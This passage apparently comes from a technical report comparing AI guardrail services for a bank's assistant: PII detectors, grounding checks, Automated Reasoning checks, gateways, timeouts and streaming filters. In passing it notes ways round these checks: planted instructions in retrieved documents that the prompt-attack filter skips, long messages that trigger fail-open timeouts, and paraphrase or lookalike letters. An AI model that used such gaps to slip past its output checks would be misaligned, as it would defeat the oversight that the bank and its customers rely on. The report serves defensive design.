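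| | Financial text, English | Privacy Filter, all PII | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information* | Two datasets | Presidio, email addresses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | | Presidio, locations | 0.52–0.62 | 0.52–0.62 |
| | | Presidio, dates and times | 0.13 | 1.00 |

All four tools in Larson and Leach's test support Social Security numbers, yet Azure missed them in about 30% of the documents that contained them. The fact that two tools list the same data type is therefore weak evidence that they will detect it equally well. But the test documents were old scans, and a bank's chat messages would look quite different. Larson and Leach also tested Amazon Comprehend, which is a separate language service, so its score of 0.77 may not apply to Bedrock's filter. They did not report precision, and a tool could reach high recall by flagging every nine-digit number. Their results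 list Azure as unable to detect dates of birth, but Microsoft's current list includes them in preview.

At the rates Uppala reports for English customer support, Privacy Filter would find about 841 of every 1,000 pieces of PII in the bank's answers and miss 159. Because its precision is low, it would also flag about 979 pieces of text that were not PII. On the same messages, its F1 score was 0.98 for email addresses but only 0.39 for names. Rule three depends on names, so an overall score may make a detector look better suited to the bank than it is.

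Presidio did worse than OpenAI's Privacy Filter on the same customer support data. Its F1 score was 0.43 in English and 0.37 in German, while Privacy Filter scored 0.60 in both. Much of the data was synthetic, so both tools may perform differently on real messages.

Presidio's date type masks nearly every time expression, including relative dates and periods, so a bank that turned it on could lose "two days" from "Transfers take two days". The bank's rule doesn't mention dates, so the adapter should leave that type off.

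*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader synthetic test with 51 types of PII in 25 languages. The paper tested five detectors on 1,000 of these records and counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the right text and had the right type.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 |

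GLiNER is an open model that finds whatever types of personal data the user names. Presidio scored low partly because it doesn't support many of the test's 51 types. The difference was largest for partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. Presidio found 2% of these, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. A bank that used Presidio on one cloud and a general language model on another could therefore hide "Jonas Keller" on both but "J. Keller" on only one.

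The definition of PII also affects which detector looks best. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compared a new model with two versions of GLiNER, using thresholds that allowed false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary chat data. The new model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under its developers' labels, but in only 9 of 14 under the datasets' original labels. The bank should therefore label its test messages by its own rule, marking Weber's name "keep" and Keller's "mask".

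Running one detector on every cloud would remove most of the differences between type lists and masks. Presidio is free, and OpenAI released Privacy Filter's weights in April 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). The bank could also train its own detector. In Uppala's tests, a smaller model outperformed Privacy Filter after training on about 100 labeled customer support examples in French, German or Spanish. On synthetic medical text, it needed about 1,000 examples.

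## Do checks for unsupported answers measure the same thing?

The bank's fourth rule allows the assistant to state only what the supplied documents support. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer a grounding check for this and describe the errors it catches as hallucinations. But an answer can go wrong in at least four ways, and each service tests for only some of them.

| Property | What has to agree |
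|---|---|
| Support | The answer and the supplied source text |
| Relevance | The answer and the customer's question |
| Truth | The answer and the facts |
| Compliance | The answer and a set of formal rules |

Suppose the bank raised its monthly account fee from 10 to 12 euros last week, but the assistant still receives the old price list. An answer that gives the fee as 10 euros is supported and relevant but false, and a grounding check should reject the correct answer of 12 euros. The services compared here can only check an answer against the text or rules the bank provides, so none of them tests directly for truth.

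### Bedrock's two scores

Bedrock's contextual grounding check takes the source text, the customer's question and the model's answer. According to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check gives each answer a grounding score and a relevance score. The operator sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and Bedrock can block or only report an answer that falls below either minimum.

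In AWS's example, the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score even though it agrees with the source.

In another of AWS's examples, the source gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes this answer as ungrounded. A program that only checked whether the answer's numbers appeared in the source would have accepted it.

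The relevance check is lenient because Bedrock divides an answer into chunks and treats the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is. An answer that explained a fee and then advertised a credit card would probably pass. If the application streams the answer as the model writes it, the customer may read an irrelevant answer before Bedrock marks it.

How strictly Bedrock judges support depends on the tier. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. Standard accepts both. In November 2026, AWS offered Standard for this check in 11 regions, including Frankfurt and Paris but not London. The same answer can get different scores in the two tiers, so a bank that changes tier has to test its thresholds again. A bank can also change tier by accident, because an update replaces the guardrail's whole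 policy configuration. If the update leaves out the tier, Bedrock goes back to Classic.

When a developer labels text as source material, Bedrock's other filters skip it unless the developer also marks it as content to guard. Without that second label, the prompt-attack filter would not examine instructions that an attacker had planted in a retrieved document. A bank that adds a grounding check to an existing guardrail should confirm that the other filters still examine its documents.

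AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists the fields Bedrock returns for each score: its type, its value, the threshold, the action taken and whether the check detected a problem. None of these identifies the sentence that lowered the score.

### Azure's list of passages

As of May 2026, Azure's groundedness detection returns a yes-or-no flag, the share of the text that is ungrounded, and a list of the ungrounded passages, according to *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, the Chinese edition of Microsoft's quickstart guide. A slower reasoning mode adds an explanation for each passage.

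The operator can set the domain to medical or generic, and the task to summarization (the default) or question answering. An adapter for the bank's assistant therefore has to select question answering and supply the question. The question can matter a great deal when the answer is short. In Microsoft's sample request, the question is how much a bank employee earns per hour, and the answer is just "12/hour".

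The source in that sample gives her pay as 10 an hour, so the answer contradicts it. Azure flags the answer, but the explanation in the sample output calls it "neutral" because the source does not mention 12 an hour. In a 2024 blog post, Microsoft described the detector as a language model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a source entails a claim, refutes it or is neutral toward it. The source refutes the claim in this sample, so the "neutral" label is wrong. The error does not affect the flag, but an application that relied on the explanation to separate contradictions from missing information could take the wrong action.

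Azure can also rewrite an ungrounded answer, though this feature was still in preview in May 2026. All four examples in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* replace a wrong detail with the one in the source. In one, the user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%, but the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%," leaves out the date, so a customer who read it in December 2026 would mistake a rate more than two years old for the current one.

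Correction also depends on the application retrieving the right document. If the application supplied the business-account price list by mistake, Azure could replace a correct personal-account fee with a wrong one. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft presented the feature as a way to bring answers closer to their source documents and did not guarantee perfect accuracy.

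Both reasoning and correction require the customer to deploy its own model, and according to the quickstart, the only supported one is the 1106 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. That model is very old, so the bank should confirm that it can still deploy it before planning to use either feature. The detector is optimized only for English. Azure accepts text in other languages, so a bank that sent it German answers would get results without an error message warning that they may be less accurate.

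### Google's sentence-by-sentence check

Google's check grounding API takes an answer and a set of source texts, which Google calls facts. It treats each sentence of the answer as one claim and cites the facts that support it. It also returns a support score from 0 to 1 for the whole answer and, on request, one for each claim. The API belongs to a search product that Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* still called Vertex AI Search in April 2026. By August, the Japanese edition of the page, *RAG でグラウンディングを確認する*, called it Agent Search.

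A claim counts as grounded only if the facts support all of it. In Google's example, an answer about the film *Titanic* reads "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The first sentence gets a citation, but the second gets none, even though Winslet was in the film. The whole answer scores 0.54, close to one half, because the support score is roughly the fraction of claims that the facts support.

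Punctuation can therefore change the result. If the model had written "It starred Kate Winslet. It starred Brad Pitt." as separate sentences, two of the three claims would have had support, and the score should have been nearer 0.67.

Google exempts sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found," from its check, but Bedrock's Classic tier lowers the score for such phrases. If a bank gave its assistant a friendlier tone, Bedrock Classic could block more of its answers, with no change on Google.

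Google's API does not take the customer's question, so a bank that moves from Bedrock to Google loses the relevance check. "The capital of UK is London" would get a citation whatever the user had asked. Google's check also has nothing to compare with the price list if a customer asks whether domestic transfers cost anything and the assistant replies "No", so the application would have to turn the reply into a full sentence first.

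### Three numbers that look alike

All three services return a number between 0 and 1, but the numbers don't mean the same thing. The next table follows the documentation described above, except that Azure's source limit comes from a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and may have changed.

| | Bedrock | Azure | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number returned | Grounding score and relevance score | Ungrounded share of the text | Approximate share of supported claims |
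| Fully supported answer | Near 1 for grounding | 0 | Near 1 |
| Uses the question | Yes | For question answering | No |
| Source limit | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters (2024) | 200 facts of 10,000 characters each |
| Answer limit | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters | 4,096 words and periods |

Azure's number is higher when more of the answer is ungrounded, the opposite of the others. If an engineer copied "block anything below 0.7" from Bedrock to Azure, the application would block a fully supported answer (an ungrounded share of 0) and deliver a completely invented one (a share of 1).

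Copying the threshold to Google gets the direction right but still changes the rule. An answer of 20 sentences with one invented fee would score about 0.95 on Google and pass. Rule four permits no unsupported statements, so the adapter should ignore the overall support score and require a citation for every sentence that Google marks as needing a check. Google's citation threshold, 0.6 by default, controls how strong the evidence for each citation must be and is separate from any cutoff the bank applies to the support score.

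Limits on the length of source text can also change a verdict. A price list of 80,000 characters fits in one Bedrock request but exceeded Azure's 2024 limit. The bank would have to choose which parts to send to Azure, and if it left out the relevant line, a correct answer would count as unsupported.

The position of a flagged sentence also needs translating. Google gives positions in bytes, and "ü" takes two bytes in the usual UTF-8 encoding while "€" takes three, so an adapter that treats Google's numbers as character counts will cut German sentences in the wrong place. Azure's reasoning mode gives positions in three different units.

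### One answer with three claims

Suppose a customer asks, "What does a checking account cost, and can I close it online?" The assistant receives this extract from the price list:

> The monthly fee for a checking account is 10 euros. Domestic transfers are free.

It answers:

> The monthly fee is 10 euros. You can close the account online. Each domestic transfer costs 1 euro.

The extract supports the sentence about the monthly fee. The sentence about closing the account is true, but the evidence is in the bank's terms and conditions, which the application did not retrieve. The sentence about transfers contradicts the extract.

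The table shows what each service should return if it judges all three sentences correctly, and one reasonable action for each result. The results are predictions from the documentation, not measurements.

| Check | Likely result | Action | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, threshold 0.7 | Grounding score below 0.7 | Block the answer | The bank's preset message |
| Azure, detection | Two passages, about 0.7 of the text | Delete both passages | "The monthly fee is 10 euros." |
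| Azure, correction | A rewritten answer | Show the new text | The monthly fee, free transfers, and possibly something about closing the account |
| Google | Support score of about 0.33, with a citation for the monthly fee only | Mark uncited sentences as unverified | All three sentences, two with a warning |

Only blocking or deleting fully enforces rule four. Google's citations would also let the application delete the two sentences, but a developer who displays the citations as footnotes may leave a false price on the screen. On Bedrock, the bank cannot delete only the unsupported sentences because it does not know which ones they are. It could send each sentence as a separate request, but this would take three checks instead of one and remove the context that a word like "it" depends on.

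Azure's correction should replace the false claim about a transfer fee with "Domestic transfers are free". Microsoft's examples do not show what happens to a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so Azure might delete, change or keep the sentence about closing the account.

The bank would probably prefer a different action for each sentence: keep the monthly fee, find the missing evidence about closing the account, and correct the transfer fee. With Azure or Google, it can get close to this in its own code:

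1. Keep the sentences that the check accepts.
2. For each sentence it rejects, search the bank's other current documents.
3. Check the sentence again with the new evidence added to the original extract.
4. Keep it if it now passes, and delete it otherwise.

The search should find the terms and conditions, which support the sentence about closing the account. The search must exclude old price lists, because one of them might support the 1-euro fee.

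Deleting unsupported sentences can leave text that is supported but more misleading than the original answer. Suppose the assistant writes, "Domestic transfers are free. Express transfers cost 5 euros," and the extract does not mention express transfers. If the application deletes the second sentence, the customer may conclude that express transfers are free too.

### From a written policy to a solver's verdict

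Some of the bank's answers depend on conditions. Its fee policy might waive the monthly fee for customers who keep at least 2,000 euros in the account or are students. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, a separate safeguard from contextual grounding, are meant for rules like this. They test an answer against formal logic:

1. The bank uploads its policy document. Bedrock identifies the main concepts, divides the text into small units, translates them into logic and combines the results, as AWS described the process in the preview version.
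2. The bank reviews and tests the result. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, this consists of logical rules, a list of variables and any custom types the rules need.
3. When the assistant answers a customer, Bedrock translates the statements into the same variables.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make logical formulas true, tests the statements against the rules.
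5. Bedrock returns its findings, and the application decides what to do with them.

For the fee policy, let B be the balance, S mean that the customer is a student, and W mean that the bank waives the fee. The rule is

W ↔ (B ≥ 2,000 or S)

where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The solver combines the rule with the facts in the answer. It then tests whether the answer's conclusion can be true, and whether the opposite can.

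| Answer | Can the conclusion be true? | Can the opposite be true? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 1,500 euros and are a student, so you pay no fee." | Yes | No | Valid |
| "You have 1,500 euros, so you pay no fee." | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| "You have 2,500 euros, so you have to pay the fee." | No | Yes | Invalid |

The names of the findings come from a list by CloudThat, a training and consulting company. "Satisfiable" means the answer may be right, depending on details it leaves out. Bedrock can illustrate such a finding with one case where the answer holds and one where it fails, according to HKU SPACE's *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS article. Here, those cases would be a student and a non-student, each with 1,500 euros. The assistant could then ask the customer whether he is a student.

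CloudThat also lists "impossible", for questions or contexts that contradict themselves, and "no translation", for text unrelated to the rules. It lists "counterexample" as another finding, but the AWS article describes counterexamples as details that Bedrock attaches to invalid findings, so an adapter should not treat them as a separate verdict.

### Why a grounding score cannot do the same job

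A grounding check that uses the fee policy as source text might give the second answer a high score, because most of the answer's wording matches the policy. Even a low score would not show that the missing fact is whether the customer is a student.

Conversely, Bedrock's Classic tier might block the first answer even though the solver proves it correct, because the tier lowers the score for reasonable inferences. The answer's conclusion follows from the policy and the customer's circumstances, but the policy never states that this customer pays no fee. The bank's specification should therefore state whether "support" includes conclusions that follow from the documents or only statements that appear in them.

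Formal rules cannot replace a grounding check either. Bedrock does not validate statements about things for which the policy has no variable. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may count as valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. Similarly, a customer with a forged student card would pass the bank's fee rule. The rule also has no variable for whether customers can close an account online, so Bedrock would not validate an answer about that.

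Neither Azure's groundedness detection nor Google's check accepts formal rules. If the bank has only a few, it could write them as ordinary code and run it on every cloud. A program that reads the customer's balance and student status from the bank's records can calculate the fee without translating anything from English. Automated Reasoning checks are more useful when the policy is long, or when the answer combines several conditions in ways the bank did not anticipate.

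### What "up to 99%" covers

When Automated Reasoning checks became generally available in August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" from language models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure in June 2026. The figure applies to Automated Reasoning checks, not to contextual grounding, and "up to" means it is a best result, not an average.

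The phrase "detecting correct responses" could mean at least two things. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers and 900 are correct. If the figure means that the check recognizes 99% of correct answers, it accepts 891 of the 900, but it could also accept any number of the 100 wrong ones. If the figure means that 99% of accepted answers are correct, and the check accepts 900, nine of those are wrong. The bank cares most about wrong answers that reach customers, and the figure limits their share of accepted answers only under the second meaning.

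AWS also promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees", which are compatible with a figure below 100% because they cover only the solver's step. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, another repost from AWS, explains that the checks combine neural networks with logical reasoning. If the translation turns "at least 2,000 euros" into "more than 2,000 euros", the solver will prove a wrong result for every customer who has exactly 2,000 euros and is not a student. As Palumbo and colleagues warned about their own logic-based monitor, enforcing the rules cannot repair a bad translation.

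AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy, and introduces automated help with improving it. Bedrock can also report its confidence in a translation, so the bank could send low-confidence answers to an employee. The bank should also write tests at the edges of each rule, such as balances of 1,999, 2,000 and 2,001 euros, because mistakes like this one don't show up anywhere else.

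### Tests of the detectors

Blue Guardrails compared Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's own grounding checks, so its comparison is closer to the bank's decision than a benchmark of similar open models would be. Caylent, a cloud consultancy, evaluated Bedrock's grounding and relevance scores for a client's legal chatbot and compared them with scores from Anthropic's Claude in multi-turn conversations. That test also used the real service, but legal answers differ from answers about bank fees, so its error rates would not carry over. Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* criticizes Microsoft's detector, but Shelf sells knowledge-management software and has a commercial interest in the subject.

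An overall accuracy figure from any such test can hide the differences that matter for rule four. If most unsupported answers in the test set contradict the source, the test will favor a detector that spots wrong numbers, even if it often accepts plausible additions. Scores for whole answers also give a service no credit for identifying the unsupported sentence.

The bank can build a more useful test from answers that its own documents fully support. For each one, it would make several copies and change one thing in each:

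- Replace a number with a wrong one.
- Attach a correct number to the wrong product, as in AWS's credit card example.
- Add a true statement that the source does not contain.
- Add a polite opening sentence.
- Join two sentences, one supported and one not.
- Replace a stated fact with a conclusion that follows from it.

The wrong number, the misplaced number and the added statement should fail on every service. The polite opening should pass, though Bedrock's Classic tier may penalize it. The joined sentence should fail everywhere, but Google would withhold a citation from the supported half too. The expected result for the conclusion depends on how the bank has defined support. Reviewers should record whether each answer should pass and which sentence is wrong, so the bank can check whether Azure and Google flag the right text.

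## What do gateways and shared formats keep, and what do they lose?

The bank could write less code for each provider by putting a shared layer between its applications and the guardrails. Such a layer can do one or more of the following:

- A *shared call* lets an application send text to any guardrail with the same code. Someone still has to configure each guardrail separately.
- A *shared result format* puts every provider's answer into the same fields, such as a verdict and a score.
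- A *compiler* reads one policy and writes each provider's settings.

Translating the policy itself would take a compiler that writes each provider's settings. Mozilla's any-guardrail, a Python library, provides a shared call and result format. According to Mozilla's announcement, *Introducing any-guardrail*, developers switch guardrails by changing a name and supplying any other parameters the new one needs. AML, Alirion's format for defining AI agents, also provides a shared call and result format. Alirion's *Guardrail Definition Specification* mentions a compiler, but that program checks agent files for errors and does not write settings for Amazon or Microsoft. To change its masking rules, a team publishes a new version of the guardrail in AWS, then enters the version number in the AML file, as Alirion's *PII Scan (Bedrock Guardrails)* shows.

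Gateways provide a shared way to call different providers' guardrails, and they enforce the result. Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* explains that Google stores the policy, while Bifrost decides when to call Model Armor and then blocks or rewrites the text. The AISIX gateway similarly leaves the content policy in AWS, according to its guide *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*.

With these tools, where a setting is stored depends on the provider. Bedrock and Model Armor store their own thresholds and topics. Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation API return severities or scores, so the calling tool has to store the cutoff. A reviewer who reads only the bank's any-guardrail code will see its Azure threshold but none of its Bedrock filter strengths or denied topics.

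Gateways also add settings that can switch a check off by accident. Bifrost's sample rule for Model Armor applies only when the model is GPT-5.4. If the bank kept that condition and moved to a newer model, Bifrost would stop calling Model Armor for the application.

### A masked answer that counts as invalid

any-guardrail returns the same kind of object for every guardrail. *Types*, a page in Mozilla's manual, lists its fields. They include a true-or-false verdict called `valid`, a score, a list of categories, changed text and the provider's action. Two more fields, `extra` and `raw`, hold whatever doesn't fit elsewhere.

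*Bedrock Guardrails*, from the same manual, explains how Amazon's results fit this format. Suppose the bank has set Bedrock to mask names and account numbers, and the assistant writes its answer about the transfer to Jonas Keller:

1. any-guardrail sends the answer to the bank's guardrail on AWS.
2. Bedrock masks the personal data and reports that it intervened. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* treats both masking and blocking as interventions.
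3. any-guardrail sets `valid` to false and the score to 1, as it does for every intervention.
4. It puts the masked text in `extra["outputs"]` and the details in `extra["assessments"]`.

If Bedrock had blocked the answer as a violent threat, the verdict and the score would have been the same. An application that withholds every invalid answer would therefore discard a masked answer that the bank wanted to deliver. The assessments still show the difference, because AWS marks each detected item there as "ANONYMIZED" or "BLOCKED".

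Bedrock's output is empty if the guardrail did nothing. Otherwise it contains the masked text or the preset message. For answers, the application can show that output if there is one and the original answer if there isn't. For prompts, the application has to read the assessments to tell these apart, because it should send a masked prompt to the model but not a preset message.

Detect mode causes the opposite problem. AWS takes no action in this mode, so any-guardrail probably reports the text as valid, with a score of 0, even if Bedrock detected an obvious threat. A bank that uses detect mode to compare providers has to read Bedrock's assessments here too.

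The shared call may also leave out information that a check needs. A grounding check needs labels that mark the source text and the customer's question, but any-guardrail's Bedrock call accepts only plain text, and Mozilla documents no parameter for these labels. Mozilla lists grounding among the supported checks, but the bank should test it through this call before relying on it for rule four.

By default, any-guardrail treats text as a prompt, so the bank needs a second guardrail object for responses. It also defaults to the working draft of the Bedrock guardrail. The bank should specify a published version, because an unfinished edit in AWS could otherwise affect live customers.

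Some gateways keep masking separate from blocking. WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* lists allow, block and mask as different outcomes. When Model Armor returns masked text, Bifrost replaces the original with it and lets the answer continue. But if two masking guardrails change the same text, Bifrost rejects the result as ambiguous, so the bank can't simply run two PII detectors side by side for extra safety.

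### What the shared score measures

any-guardrail's score has a different meaning for each backend. The next table draws on Mozilla's pages for Bedrock and five others: Mozilla's *Azure Content Safety*, *OpenAI Moderation*, *Lakera Guard Guardrail*, *gpt-oss-safeguard* and *Poly Guard*. Lakera Guard is a commercial service that detects threats such as prompt attacks, and PolyGuard is a guard model for 17 languages. The thresholds are the library's defaults.

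| Backend | Score | Text is invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | 1 for an intervention, otherwise 0 | Bedrock intervened |
| Azure | Severity divided by 7 | Severity is at least 2, or a blocklist matches |
| OpenAI | Highest probability in any category | OpenAI flags it, or the score is above 0.5 |
| Lakera Guard | Highest confidence level, from 0.2 to 1, or 0 if nothing is detected | Lakera flags it |
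| gpt-oss-safeguard | None | The model answers "VIOLATION" |
| PolyGuard | None | The model finds harm, or the library can't read its answer |

A score of 0.29 from Azure represents a severity of 2 and makes a text invalid, but the same score from OpenAI leaves the text valid unless OpenAI has flagged it. An application that applied its own cutoff to the score would therefore change the policy when it switched providers.

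The score can also conflict with the verdict. A text that matches an Azure blocklist is invalid even if its severity, and therefore its score, is 0. Operators can set any-guardrail to average the severities of Azure's four categories instead of using the highest. A text with the maximum violence severity of 7 and zeros elsewhere then averages 1.75, which is below the threshold of 2, so the library reports it as valid.

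The list of categories keeps more, because it has separate fields for severity and score. It includes Azure's original severities and OpenAI's probabilities for 13 categories, but it stays empty for Bedrock. If the bank wrote code to alert an employee whenever the hate category was triggered, the code would work with Azure and OpenAI but never send an alert for Bedrock, and no error would appear.

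A tool can avoid some of these problems by keeping the provider's own scale. WSO2's gateway lets operators set an Azure threshold from 0 to 7 for each harm category. The gateway blocks content at or above the threshold, and a setting of −1 turns the category off. An engineer who entered 0 to turn a category off would block every message, because even harmless text has a severity of at least 0.

### Two ways to reach a severity of 7

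AML uses one severity scale, from 0 to 10, for all providers. For each provider, the bank would write an adapter that calls the provider and returns the result in AML's format. The adapter can be a web service or a function on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs. Each agent has its own severity threshold and an action (block, warn, log or escalate) for text that reaches that threshold. AML treats masking and blocking as separate kinds of result.

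The simplest way to convert a provider's value v, on a scale that ends at m, is

severity = 10 × v / m

On a 10-point scale, Azure's medium severity of 4 out of 6 becomes 6.7, which rounds to 7. An OpenAI score of 0.7 out of 1 also becomes 7. But Azure's number measures how serious the content is, while OpenAI describes its category scores as confidence. The Azure score might come from a factual message about a mass shooting, and the OpenAI score from a mild remark about slapping someone. An agent with a threshold of 7 would block both and log the same severity for each.

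Alirion's *Content Moderation (Azure AI Content Safety)* includes an example adapter that uses a different conversion. The next table compares this conversion with the proportional formula and any-guardrail.

| Azure severity | Proportional, 0–10 | Alirion's example, 0–10 | any-guardrail, 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3–4 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 7 | 5–6 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 10 | 8–10 | 0.86 |

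Alirion recommends a threshold of 7 for agents that should block only severe content. With a proportional adapter, the same threshold would also block medium content. Two programmers who both follow Alirion's own table could still convert Azure's 4 differently, one to 5 and the other to 6, and their adapters would then act differently at a threshold of 6.

The specification also gives two accounts of where the conversion takes place. One passage puts it in the team's adapter, while another has the AML runtime, which runs the agents, convert the provider's scale. If the adapter's author relied on the second passage and the runtime did not convert the score, Azure's 4 would remain a 4. Medium-severity content would then fall below Alirion's recommended threshold of 5 and get through.

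AML keeps the provider's full response in a `raw` field, so auditors can still check the original value. But the agent's threshold applies only to the converted number. A safer record would show the original value, its scale and whether it measures confidence or severity. The bank could then use labeled examples to choose a threshold for each provider, and compare the resulting actions instead of the scores.

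### Timeouts and fallbacks

If a check times out, the calling software must either let the text through (*failing open*) or refuse it (*failing closed*). The bank's fifth rule requires failing closed.

Suppose 500 of the bank's 100,000 daily messages time out, and 1% of all messages are forbidden. If timeouts happen at random, failing open lets about 5 forbidden messages through unchecked, and failing closed refuses about 495 permitted ones. But if very long messages make the check time out, an attacker could use them to get past a system that fails open.

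Gateways handle these failures differently. In AISIX's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, setting `fail_open` to false blocks a request when OpenAI's check fails or times out. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that returns status code 403 for a violation. It returns 503 if the call to Bedrock fails and the operator has disabled failing open. The separate codes let an application tell the customer to try again later instead of implying that the message broke a rule.

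Bifrost returns status 400 when Model Armor blocks a text, so an application that expects MuleSoft's 403 would need new code. Bifrost's guide treats a timeout as a failed call but does not specify whether the text then gets through. The bank would have to test this by cutting off the connection to Model Armor.

When a check fails, AML assigns the text a severity. By default, if a check hasn't finished within 500 milliseconds, the text gets a severity of 10, which reaches every threshold. Alirion treats this as equivalent to failing closed. A severity of 0 would be equivalent to failing open, and 5 would affect only agents with strict thresholds. The default wait is shorter than SingGuard's average time per example, even in its faster hybrid mode.

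A severity of 10 triggers whatever action the agent is set to take, which may not be a refusal. One of Alirion's sample agents only warns about harmful output, so after a timeout the unchecked answer would still reach the customer. To enforce rule five, the bank would have to choose "block" for every such check. Its logs should also mark timeouts separately, since a greeting whose check timed out would have the same severity as a bomb plan.

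AML's settings for masking fit the bank's policy less well. The agent has no severity threshold for a masking check, only a choice between "apply" and "reject". "Apply" delivers the masked text, but Alirion does not define what "apply" does after a timeout. "Reject" stops the answer if masking fails, but the specification says it also stops the answer if masking changes anything. Neither setting clearly meets the bank's need to deliver masked answers and refuse only when the check fails.

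AML can also retry a failed check and then switch to a fallback guardrail. Alirion's example allows two attempts of 300 milliseconds each, with a 100-millisecond pause between them, so the fallback may start only after 700 milliseconds. The example's fallback is a simpler built-in check for personal data, so during an outage the bank's masking rule would still run but might detect fewer types of data.

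A fallback on another cloud might be as thorough as the main check, but the bank would have to translate its policy into that provider's settings. It would also need to send test messages to the fallback regularly. Otherwise, it might discover a mistake in those settings only during an outage.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Many chat applications stream answers, displaying the text in chunks as the model writes it. A guardrail can delay the display until it has checked the whole answer, or check the text as it arrives. Bifrost's guide to Model Armor contains two conflicting notes about streaming. According to one, Bifrost collects the complete answer and then checks it. According to the other, Model Armor's output checks work only for answers that are not streamed. If the second note is correct, a bank that turns on streaming loses those checks.

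Checking each chunk separately can miss forbidden text that spans two chunks. The bank's internal account numbers are "NB-" followed by eight digits. If the model writes "NB-4821" in one chunk and "7730" in the next, neither chunk contains a full account number. Checking all the text so far would find the number, but the customer would already have seen the first part. The bank can prevent this by always holding back the last ten characters, because an unfinished account number can't be longer than that.

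Some patterns have no maximum length, so a fixed buffer is not enough. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) presents an exact method for a limited set of such patterns. The policy is a fixed sequence of rules, each with two patterns. A rule blocks the answer once both of its patterns have appeared anywhere in the answer.

The reference method searches the entire answer again after each chunk. Frost's method stores how much of each pattern it has already matched, so it reads only the new characters. Frost proves that both methods withhold the same chunk for every policy in the allowed pattern language, every text and every way of splitting it into chunks. The paper calls this *release-boundary equivalence* because the methods agree whenever the software must decide whether to release more text.

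An example from the paper uses a rule that blocks answers containing both the word "color" and the word "shape":

| New chunk | Answer so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | "Color" matches for now |
| "s " | colors | The match disappears |
| "color " | colors color | "Color" matches permanently |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Both words match, so the software withholds "shape" |

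A program that permanently recorded the match after the first chunk would wrongly block "colors shape".

Frost tested Python and TypeScript versions on about 202,000 cases and found no disagreement with the reference method. For a 16,384-character answer split into 64-character chunks, Frost's method took 30.2 milliseconds and repeated searching took 96.6. With 512-character chunks, repeated searching was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4 for Frost's method.

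The result, from August 2026, applies only to exact patterns made of basic English characters. Text can get past these patterns if it is paraphrased or uses foreign letters that look like English ones. Frost ran the tests on software from the author's own company and measured whether the methods agreed, not how much harmful text they caught. The method also can't take back text that the customer has already seen.

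A learned classifier is harder to use on partial answers because later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. "You should kill" may look like a threat until the next chunk adds "the background process". Frost mentions SentGuard, which waits for a complete sentence, and Qwen3Guard-Stream, which classifies each token (a word or part of a word) as it arrives. Waiting for the sentence gives the classifier more context but delays the answer.

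### Translating exact rules

Researchers in network security built compilers for their own policies long ago. Preda, Cuppens-Boulahia and colleagues (2009), in *Reliable Process for Security Policy Deployment*, describe one that turns a single policy into settings for firewalls, encrypted connections and intrusion detectors:

1. An administrator writes rules about who may use which network service, without assigning the rules to particular devices.
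2. The compiler finds the shortest path between the two parts of the network and selects the devices on it that can enforce each rule.
3. A second compiler writes the rule in each device's own language.

If a rule requires an encrypted connection and no suitable devices are available, the compiler issues a warning. A guardrail compiler could similarly warn the bank that Foundry's grounding check does not work for agents.

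The second compiler also has to account for differences in how devices apply their rules. Some firewalls apply the first rule that matches, while others apply the last, so the compiler must put an exception before the general rule on the first kind and after it on the second. A guardrail compiler would have to handle "high" in a similar way, because it has opposite effects on Bedrock and Foundry.

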